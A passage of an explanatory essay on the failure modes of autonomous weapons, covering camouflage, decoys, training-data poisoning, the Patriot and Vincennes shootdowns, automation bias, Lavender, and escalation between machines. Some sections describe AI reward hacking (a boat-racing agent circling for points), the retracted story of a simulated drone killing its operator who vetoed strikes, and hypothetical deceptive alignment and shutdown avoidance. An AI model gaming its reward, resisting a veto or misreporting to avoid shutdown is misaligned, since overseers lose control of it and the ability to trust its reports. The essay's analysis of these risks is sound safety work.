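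In 2023, Russian forces laid car tyres across the wings of bombers. US Central Command's chief technology officer later said that many vision models have difficulty recognizing a plane from above when it has tyres on its wings, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*.

Ordinary camouflage may be a bigger problem for these systems than novel conditions. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because they are camouflaged, Air Force Times reported. His figure is an estimate, not a test result, but he had little reason to understate what his own industry's software can do.

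Decoys cause false alarms instead of missed targets. Steckler reports that both sides in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood copies of weapons, as well as fake bunkers, smokescreens and cloaks that hide body heat. There are no reliable counts of how often these deceive software, and they deceive people too. But when targets are rare, even a few good decoys can make alarms much less reliable. If 50 of the harmless objects in the earlier example were decoys that looked just like military vehicles, the share of correct alarms would fall from 32 to 24 percent.

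An enemy could also sabotage the software before it reaches the battlefield by corrupting its training data. If someone slips misleading pictures or false labels into that data, the model learns to confuse targets with other things. Testers may not notice, because test pictures from the same source can contain the same errors. Steckler cites reports that Chinese soldiers train to counter AI with methods that include corrupting enemy data. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case in which corrupted training data made a weapon fail in combat.

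### Too few pictures

More varied training data would prevent many of these failures, but armed forces often can't get it. A car company can film pedestrians from every angle, whereas the US Air Force has few pictures of Russian or Chinese surface-to-air missiles, and many of those were taken from above.

Camouflage researchers have the same problem. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) covers 15 types of military vehicle, with just 24 training pictures of each. The researchers could find pictures of camouflaged vehicles for only seven types. For multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to hide vehicles from several kinds of sensor, they found 69 pictures of four types. Most showed the vehicles close up from the ground, so the test mainly measured how well similar vehicles could be told apart, not how well they could be found from the air.

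Armed forces also fail to save or organize data they could use. When the Maven team tried to build software for hunting submarines, it found that the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission. An official running an Army AI project said in 2024 that the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled.

Engineers can fill some of the gaps with artificial pictures, for example by editing photographs with generative AI. This works best for changes they can already describe, such as branches on a known howitzer. It helps much less with a vehicle or disguise that nobody on their side has seen.

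### The comparison with driverless cars

Driverless cars show how hard it is to prepare an autonomous system for every situation, even with plenty of data. Steckler notes that Waymo has collected more than 500,000 hours of real driving where it expects its cars to operate. The cars drive only on roads the company has validated, but they still have trouble with some weather and unexpected obstacles. Remote staff in the United States and the Philippines instruct them in difficult situations.

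Steckler concludes that reliability will be even harder to achieve in combat. This seems right for a drone that must find its own targets in a town. A self-driving car that cannot interpret a scene can usually slow down, or stop and wait for guidance from a remote operator, but jamming may cut a drone off from its operator. Soldiers also disguise themselves whenever they can, whereas road users rarely try to fool a car.

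For other weapons, the comparison with self-driving cars is too pessimistic. A drone that steers into a marked truck doesn't have to obey traffic lights or predict what a cyclist will do. It can also miss fairly often and still be useful, while a car that crashed on one trip in four would not be.

Fixing one weakness in an automated car can also create another. Steckler describes an experiment in which researchers trained automated vehicles on crash data. The vehicles learned to swerve so aggressively that they crashed more often.

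### Wrongly specified goals

A system may recognize everything correctly and still do the wrong thing because its designers gave it the wrong goal. Designers usually express a goal as something the software can measure, such as points, and the measure may leave out part of what they want. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to steer the boat in circles in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and never finished the race.

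The closest military example is the head-on gun attacks in DARPA's simulated dogfights. The contest rewarded damage and did not enforce the safety rules that human pilots follow, so the winning program could make such attacks without penalty.

The events in a much more famous story did not happen. In 2023 Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said the drone killed its operator when the operator refused permission for some strikes and, after being told not to do that, destroyed the tower the operator used to send it orders. Improve the News' *US military denies AI-controlled drone killed its operator* reported that the Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

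The story describes a real kind of design error, since rewarding a drone for destroying targets gives it no reason to obey a veto. But the drone would have needed to work out that the operator was causing the refusals, where the operator was, and what would happen if it attacked the tower. A guidance module that tracks a truck in a video feed can't do any of this.

Lists of technical risks often mix common failures with ones that nobody has seen in a narrow weapon. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) lists nine risks and illustrates most of them with invented scenarios. The table compares this list with the public evidence.

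| Risk | Meaning | Evidence in narrow military systems |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box decisions | People can't tell why the software gave an answer | Common with neural networks |
| Immeasurability | Tests can't reveal every possible behaviour | Good, as with the Marines |
| Degradation | Accuracy falls when the world changes | Strong, as with Maven |
| No understanding of human values | Software can't weigh a civilian's life unless people build in some rule for it | True of all of them |
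| Reward hacking | Software earns a high score without doing what people wanted | Games and simulations only |
| Specification gaming | Software exploits a loophole in its rules | Games and simulations only |
| Goal misgeneralization | Software pursues a different goal in a new setting | None that is clearly more than a recognition error |
| Stop button problem | Software resists shutdown | None |
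| Deceptive alignment | Software behaves well only under supervision | None |

Some weapons, such as the original Harpy or a drone that has lost its link, keep going when their operators want them to stop, but they aren't resisting their operators. Deception would require software that could tell a test from real use and had some reason to behave differently in each. Colijn and Podar imagine a surveillance system that reports false targets to avoid being switched off for poor performance, but an object detector turns pictures into labels and has no representation of being switched off.

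There are no public cases of deception or resistance by these systems, and they lack the abilities that either would need. Together, these facts are stronger evidence that neither has happened than the lack of public cases would be alone, because armed forces keep many failures secret.

### Retraining and narrow areas of use

Many engineers would argue that armed forces can contain distribution shift by retraining systems often and using each one only where it works. There is good evidence for retraining. When Maven's first algorithm went to US Africa Command, staff retrained it six times in five days, according to C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018). After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Maven team gathered new satellite images and had algorithms retrained overnight, as Manson recounts in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026).

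But updating software quickly doesn't always solve the problem quickly. Kraus writes that US forces were frequently passing Maven's findings to Ukraine by May 2022, about three months into the war, after solving some early technical problems. During those months, American analysts were checking the software's output from a distance. An army that relied on the same software in its own weapons would have had to fight with it during that time.

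The enemy can also keep changing how its vehicles look. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), he says developers would need thousands of pictures of the new paint to retrain the software, after which the enemy could change it again. If retraining takes one week and the trucks get new paint every two weeks, the software is out of date half the time. Repainting trucks also takes time and money, so it isn't clear which side could keep this up longer.

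Restricting where a weapon operates can be more effective because it can raise the proportion of legitimate targets among the objects the weapon encounters. Manson describes an argument she heard for autonomous weapons in the western Pacific. In a war, the United States could declare part of the sea a combat zone and give civilian ships time to leave. The software would then only have to find ships, not identify them.

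Suppose 40 enemy warships and 10 fishing boats remain in the zone. The detector from the earlier example would, on average, raise 38 correct alarms and 0.1 false ones, so nearly every alarm would be right. But software that can't tell one ship from another would also flag the fishing boats, and one in five of its targets would be civilian. The argument therefore depends on the fishing boats having left, which the software can't check, and on US ships staying out of the zone.

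People also notice mistakes more easily when a system has a narrow use. Luke Cropsey, a US Air Force official, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators of such systems still have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like. That knowledge helps only if someone sees the results before the weapon acts on them.

On land, armed forces can rarely clear an area of civilians, and limiting a weapon to a smaller search area may not be enough to protect them. The Russian drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike apparently had only one petrol station to search, and it still killed three people.

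## Does a human supervisor prevent mistakes?

Someone who sees a machine's output before the weapon fires can correct it, but only by noticing that something is wrong and knowing how to intervene. Crews of the US Army's Patriot missile batteries twice failed to do this during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and three friendly airmen died. The crew of the US warship Vincennes made a different kind of mistake in 1988, when they misread correct data from their equipment. Supervision does prevent some mistakes, mainly in slow engagements where the supervisor has information that the machine lacks.

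### The Tornado

Patriot needs an operator's approval for each shot in semi-automatic mode but not in automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces this design to Safeguard, an earlier American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to work at the edge of space, while Patriot works lower, where the sky is more crowded and identification mistakes are more likely.

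Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait while a Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that Patriot's computer misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, as the aircraft began its descent. The crew's screen showed the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and got no reply. The crew believed they were under attack and fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

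The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on false alarms or on Iraq's particular missiles.

Several other safeguards had already failed. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered types from all over the world. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, and its crew didn't know. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification check. Its communications equipment was still coming from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

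Human approval did not prevent the battery's crew from shooting down a friendly Tornado jet, even though the crew followed the rules. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode, so a person had to approve the shot. US Central Command's investigators found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

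### The Hornet

After the Tornado, the batteries switched their launchers to standby, apparently because commanders wanted another check before anything fired. This precaution failed on 2 April, when, by Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only for crews to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its seeker, found no missile, and hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

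Other accounts differ. According to Central Command's summary of its investigation, described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries mistook White's aircraft for a missile within seconds of each other. Each battery's report made the operators more confident in the other's, and the command centre ordered two launches. A 2019 CNA report, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, says that the operator approved the Patriot system's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

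These accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley led the Army's study of the human side of the shootdowns, so his version deserves weight, but Central Command's summary also came from an official investigation. In every account, nobody caught the error. If the summary is right, the second battery made things worse because its report looked like independent confirmation, although two batteries with the same kind of radar and software can easily make the same mistake.

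### What the Army changed

The Air Force then barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Luckily, the batteries faced no more ballistic missiles.

In July 2003 an Army briefing recommended that crews operate Patriot manually. It also said that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). "Autonomous" here probably means working without contact with headquarters, which is how the British inquiry used the word. A battery can be autonomous in this sense while a person approves every shot.

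A later Army manual, which Brookings quotes, allows crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode. Crews can still choose automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and they typically do. The restriction to manual mode protects pilots only if Patriot classifies their aircraft correctly. In 2003 Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and reported a ballistic missile where there was only the Hornet, so the manual would have permitted automatic mode in both cases.

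Better identification would address that problem more directly. A later version of Patriot, in testing from 2016, had changes intended to improve friend-or-foe identification and reduce false tracks, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every failure of the aircraft's identification equipment.

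Two of Patriot's 11 engagements during the war, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. The batteries had only nine ballistic missiles to engage. Because missiles were so rare compared with friendly flights, even a very low rate of misidentification made a high share of the engagements wrong.

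### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis air defence system, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code, but the crew came to believe it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them and gaining speed.

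The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The crew warned the aircraft by radio several times and got no answer. The ship's missiles killed all 290 people on the aircraft.

The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that an operator had probably picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because he had left his identification equipment set to that area. Crew members also reported that the airliner was descending when the ship's data showed it climbing. The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack might have led crew members to distort the data without realizing it.

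The control room's large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small display to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Later analysts pointed out that the system had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the distant aircraft's data.

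The inquiry recommended clearer altitude displays. The Navy also started a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which developed new displays and ways of training crews.

More scepticism about Patriot might have saved the Tornado, but the passengers on Flight 655 would have lived if the crew had believed the altitude Aegis recorded. Operators need to know which of a machine's outputs are reliable and which are guesses. Aegis measured altitude directly, whereas Patriot inferred what an object was from its flight path.

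### Why people supervise badly

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that nobody should expect them to. People lose attention when nothing unusual happens for hours. Automation gives them less to do but often more indicators to watch, and when something goes wrong, they first have to work out what is happening.

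Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. A long run of correct answers encourages it, and the organization can too. Scharre recounts that an Army investigation criticized Patriot units for "trusting the system without question". Some of this trust is reasonable. If a system is right 99 times out of 100, checking every answer rarely finds an error, and a crew that hesitates when a missile is coming may die.

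If Hawley's account is right, unclear modes caused the loss of the Hornet. The officer knew what "ready" normally meant, but didn't know or had forgotten that launchers in automatic mode would fire once they were ready. The standby setting was supposed to restore human control, but under it the order to ready the launchers caused them to fire.

Supervisors also lose skill because they rarely do the task themselves. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced its Patriot crews' experience and training. Hawley thinks automation often requires more training, because operators must understand a complex system well enough to know when it is wrong. In his view, a system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if someone is at the controls.

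When supervision fails, the operator may get the blame. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the "ready" order, because he did not stop the missile after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight. Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. Blaming the operator can also leave the underlying fault in place, since a reprimand does not make the launcher modes clearer.

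Hawley had warned about these problems in a 1992 paper that wasn't published until 2005. He recalls that a member of the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. He doesn't claim to have foreseen the particular shootdowns. He says researchers can predict the kinds of error that automation will cause much better than when or how often those errors will happen.

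### What experiments found

Experiments can isolate automation bias, which accident inquiries can't do. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to prompt them, those students responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

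Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after seeing advice they were told came from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. A short course on AI could therefore make an operator more likely to rely on it too much than no course would.

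The survey's respondents were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers, so the study is better evidence about how knowledge affects trust than about how often a Patriot crew would make a mistake.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) had people decide whether to launch simulated drone strikes, first showing them pictures of the civilians who could die to make the stakes feel more real. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people changed their minds more than half of the time, even though they had been told it could be wrong, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

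Trained professionals can also be misled by a machine's errors. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others. The trial was small and its results may not carry over to combat, but the doctors had 75 minutes for six cases, far longer than an air defence crew gets.

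### Twenty seconds for a name

Human supervisors may also fail to prevent mistakes when they approve targets from a list, as with Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target at one stage of the war and added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the report, the main check was whether the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

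The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. Checking only that a target was a man would have caught the errors in which the system had picked out a woman, but no others, even if reviewers had taken twice as long. But the figures come from anonymous sources, and outsiders have no review logs to test either the officers' account or the military's. The military's statement describes what analysts were supposed to do, so it could be true even if some of them did much less.

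### How much harm before someone regains control

A supervisor who can't prevent a weapon's first mistake may still prevent later ones. Scharre argues that the danger of a fault depends largely on how much damage the weapon can do before a person regains control. The damage depends on how quickly the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it has, how far it can travel and how long people take to stop it.

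Suppose a faulty weapon attacks two wrong targets a minute and its supervisor needs ten minutes to understand the problem and stop it:

2 wrong engagements per minute × 10 minutes = 20 wrong engagements

If a person had to approve each attack, they would have a chance to stop the weapon after the first mistake, or even before it. How much this helps depends on how often the person notices. If an approver has the same chance p of catching each error and stops the weapon on catching one, the average number of wrong attacks before that is:

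(1 − p) ÷ p

| Chance of catching each error | Average number of wrong attacks before the first catch |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 |
| 25 percent | 3 |
| 10 percent | 9 |
| 5 percent | 19 |

An approver who catches only one error in 20 does little better than the supervisor who takes ten minutes to react. The real result could be worse, because someone fooled once by a false track may well believe it again. It could be better if reports of the first mistake arrive quickly.

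Ammunition limits how many wrong targets a weapon can attack. The radar-hunting Harpy can destroy only one because it destroys itself in the attack. Scharre compares it with a reusable drone that carries several missiles and could repeat the same mistake until it ran out of them. He adds that identical weapons can share a software fault. If 50 drones had the fault in the example, they could attack 1,000 wrong targets in those ten minutes. Thousands of soldiers, by contrast, are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

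### Training, limits and a minimum time

Of the possible remedies, Hawley's findings most directly support better training. He wants crews to practise difficult cases in which the machine is wrong, until they learn when to trust it. After 2003 the Army added such cases and taught operators to question Patriot's classifications. But by 2017, he writes, it had not substantially lengthened the training, and soldiers still left these jobs before they became really proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script. Even with more money, instructors couldn't rehearse every extreme situation.

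Limits on area, duration and ammunition work even when the supervisor isn't paying attention. In the example, a weapon that shut down after two minutes would make at most four wrong attacks. Scharre compares the Harpy, which can search for more than two and a half hours, with HARM, an American anti-radar missile that flies for about four and a half minutes. If both mistook friendly radars for the enemy's, the Harpy would have far more opportunity to find one. However, these limits also mean that the weapon finds fewer real targets.

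In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that can't tolerate any delay would be exempt. The group argues that people can't form even a minimal picture of a situation in less than about three seconds, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. One of the two studies it cites tested car drivers in a laboratory, so the figures may not apply to a crew assessing several radar tracks.

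The proposal would probably not have prevented any of the failures described above. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute before it shot down the Tornado, which is 12 times the proposed minimum of five seconds. Rogers had 44 times the minimum, and even the 20 seconds reported for Lavender is four times the minimum. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds, but the inquiry's figure is better evidence because the inquiry had witness statements from both countries. Patriot might also be exempt as a defensive system.

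The rule would matter more for a new attack drone that could otherwise choose a target and fire within a second. It would make human involvement the default, and a commander would have to justify removing it. Jamming would still be a problem, because a drone without a radio link can't receive a person's decision. If commanders waived the rule whenever they expected jamming, it wouldn't apply in the conditions where autonomous weapons are most useful and hardest to stop. The group says that five seconds is a minimum, and that operators also need training, good displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

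### When a supervisor helps

Human supervision has sometimes worked very well. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to judge the report. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, which the system did not take into account, and he reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack.

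A person approving an attack on a parked vehicle is often in a better position than Petrov was. They may have time to ask another unit whether it has troops there, look from a second angle, or wait. Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2019 CNA report, recommends using unmanned systems to make such checks. Because no one dies if the machine is lost, its operators can let it move closer and make sure of the target instead of firing early in self-defence. Hawley accepts, however, that people who insist on controlling each shot could be overwhelmed by a mass of ballistic missiles.

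People also kill by mistake when they make every decision themselves, so a supervised machine may still be safer than a person alone. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 after a Houthi attack with drones and missiles. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the mistake to many problems, some systemic, and mentions the added stress on crews and equipment. The case was not purely human error, since a modern cruiser's crew depends heavily on automated systems.

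Before the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, American personnel followed a white car for about eight hours and decided that its driver was preparing an attack. He worked for an aid organization, and the strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The personnel had plenty of time, but they spent much of it interpreting what they saw to fit what they already believed.

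## What can happen when opposing autonomous systems meet?

When the autonomous systems of two hostile states meet, they can start a fight that neither government wanted, even if each system does exactly what its designers intended. Nobody knows how likely this is. The best-documented cases of harmful interactions between programs come from financial markets, and most of the military evidence comes from wargames.

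### How two working systems can start a fight

Suppose two hostile navies have unmanned patrol boats. Navy A's boats approach and identify any vessel that points a targeting radar at them. Navy B's boats switch on their targeting radar when an unknown vessel comes near. Both rules are sensible. But if a current carries one of A's boats towards one of B's, B's boat will switch on its radar and A's boat will come closer. If B allows its boats to fire in self-defence, B's boat might then fire on the approaching vessel without breaking any of its instructions.

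Both navies may have tested their boats thoroughly, but neither could test them against the other's. B keeps its software secret and can change it overnight. Exercises among A's own boats would not reveal the problem either, because none of them would switch on a radar when another approached. Officers on the two sides could probably clear up the misunderstanding in an hour, but the boats react within seconds.

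Safety researchers call an accident like this, in which no single part is faulty, a normal accident. A navy that worked out how its opponent's boats react could also cause the same outcome deliberately by provoking them. Scharre includes such manipulation by an enemy among the possible causes of failure in autonomous weapons.

### A small illustration of feedback

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each side answers every hostile act with one that is g times as large. After n responses, the latest act is gⁿ times as large as the first.

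| Each side answers with | After 5 exchanges | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times what it received | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 times | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| 1.2 times | 2.5 | 6.2 | 38 |

A conflict dies down if each response is 0.8 times as strong as the action it answers, but grows 38-fold over 20 responses if each is 1.2 times as strong. A side can reach 1.2 without being aggressive if it intends to answer in kind but overestimates the other side's action by 20 percent.

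At one exchange a day, governments have twenty days over the twenty exchanges to telephone each other and change their orders. Speed doesn't make each response larger, but at one exchange a second, all twenty are over in twenty seconds, which leaves people no time to make the next response smaller.

One restrained side may be enough to stop the escalation. If A responds with 1.2 times the force it received and B with 0.8 times, each pair of responses multiplies the force by 0.96, so the conflict slowly shrinks. If A responds with 1.5 times, each pair multiplies the force by 1.2, and the conflict grows despite B's restraint.

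In real fighting, boats run out of ammunition, and a missile may need minutes to reach its target however quickly the software launches it. The twenty-second scenario is more plausible for cyberattacks, jamming or weapons already close together than for fleets hundreds of kilometres apart.

### The 2010 stock market crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was nearly 990 points, or 9.1 percent, below where it had started the day (Posner, *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*). Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and shares, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

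Traders were already nervous about economic news from Europe when a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It completed the sale in 20 minutes, although a sale of that size would normally take about five hours.

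High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but kept only about 200, according to the official report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This trading raised the volume, which made the selling program sell faster even though few firms wanted to hold what it sold. The price fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes, according to the report as quoted in Mother Jones (2010).

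*The Flash Crash*, an analysis of detailed trading records, found that the high-frequency traders traded in the same way as on the three previous days, and concluded that they did not cause the crash. Habits that had been harmless from Monday to Wednesday seem to have become part of a collapse on Thursday, when there was a very large sale in a nervous market. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at one of the two regulators, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

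In a letter to the SEC, the exchange operator CME Group said the E-mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second before the exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. Buyers then returned and prices began to recover. The pause had to be automatic because no person could have ordered it that quickly.

### Knight Capital

Two years later the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trading on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC (2013), staff had incorrectly installed new code in the software that sent the firm's orders to the market. This activated an old function that Knight no longer used but had never removed. The function could not detect when it had completed an order, so it kept sending more. It sent over 4 million orders, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

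Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and it did not act on them. It also lacked a control that compared the orders leaving the software with those coming in.

Unlike the 2010 crash, this accident began with a fault in one firm's software. It is still relevant to weapons because the other firms' programs, working normally, traded with Knight and increased its losses. A military opponent would have even less reason to hold back, since it would probably mistake a malfunction for an attack.

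### What markets have that battlefields lack

An exchange can make all traders stop at once, including those who would rather continue. After the 2010 crash, US regulators set up trial schemes for cancelling trades and for circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp move, as WatersTechnology reports. Investigators of the crash had records of every order. When prices fall too far, other investors can profit by buying, which helps to end the fall.

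Stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades, but nobody can halt two opposing navies in the same way or reverse a sinking. Each side would have records only of its own systems and might keep them secret. Even in markets, safeguards have limits. In 2012, Knight Capital's faulty software traded for 45 minutes despite the changes made after the 2010 flash crash.

The closest military substitutes help people talk to each other. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea. States would share information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning. This could prevent some misunderstandings and help governments settle others before they retaliate,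 but it could not interrupt an exchange that lasts twenty seconds.

A state can also build a circuit breaker into its own weapons, for example by making a boat withdraw after one shot until a person has reviewed what happened. Breaking Defense reports that participants in a wargame run by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Stanford's Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and unmanned vessels even if China rejected or broke them. This fits the arithmetic above, in which one side's restraint can be enough. But a boat that stops firing during a real attack may be lost, and an enemy who knows about the pause can exploit it.

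### RAND's wargame

The best-known wargame on this subject appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND. It imagined a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organization, gives an account of the moves:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system. It had little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
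2. Japan and the United States held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on fully autonomous settings. China only watched.
3. On the instructions of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship.
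5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their unmanned aircraft, and they sank a Chinese submarine with a crew. These were the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. China declared victory. The Americans said that they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

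RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but in the sequence above, misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much. The Americans could not interpret a blockade designed by software, and the Chinese players may have thought that attacking machines carried little risk. RAND also reported that players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. Such a signal could fail, because an opponent may be unable to see the setting or may read it as preparation for an attack.

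RAND judged escalation least likely when people decide and machines fight, and most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. The Japanese and American side was closer to the safer arrangement, but that arrangement left the initiative to China. The game can't show that the arrangement mattered, because the Chinese side also started with more aggressive aims. RAND called its report exploratory, and other players might have ended the crisis at the third move.

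### Later experiments

CSIS ran a more controlled test in 2023, described in its *Algorithmic Stability*. Twenty-nine people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, took charge of a fictional country, Green State, and faced a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State, over three rounds. The organizers scripted Purple State to escalate in every round. They randomly split the players into two groups, which received the same information except that only one group knew how capable Purple State's AI was.

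The groups did not differ significantly in how they first responded or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. But in the last round, after Purple State had launched widespread conventional attacks, the players who knew about its AI chose limited strikes, while those who didn't chose a harder conventional response. Some players in the second group argued for escalating to make the other side back down.

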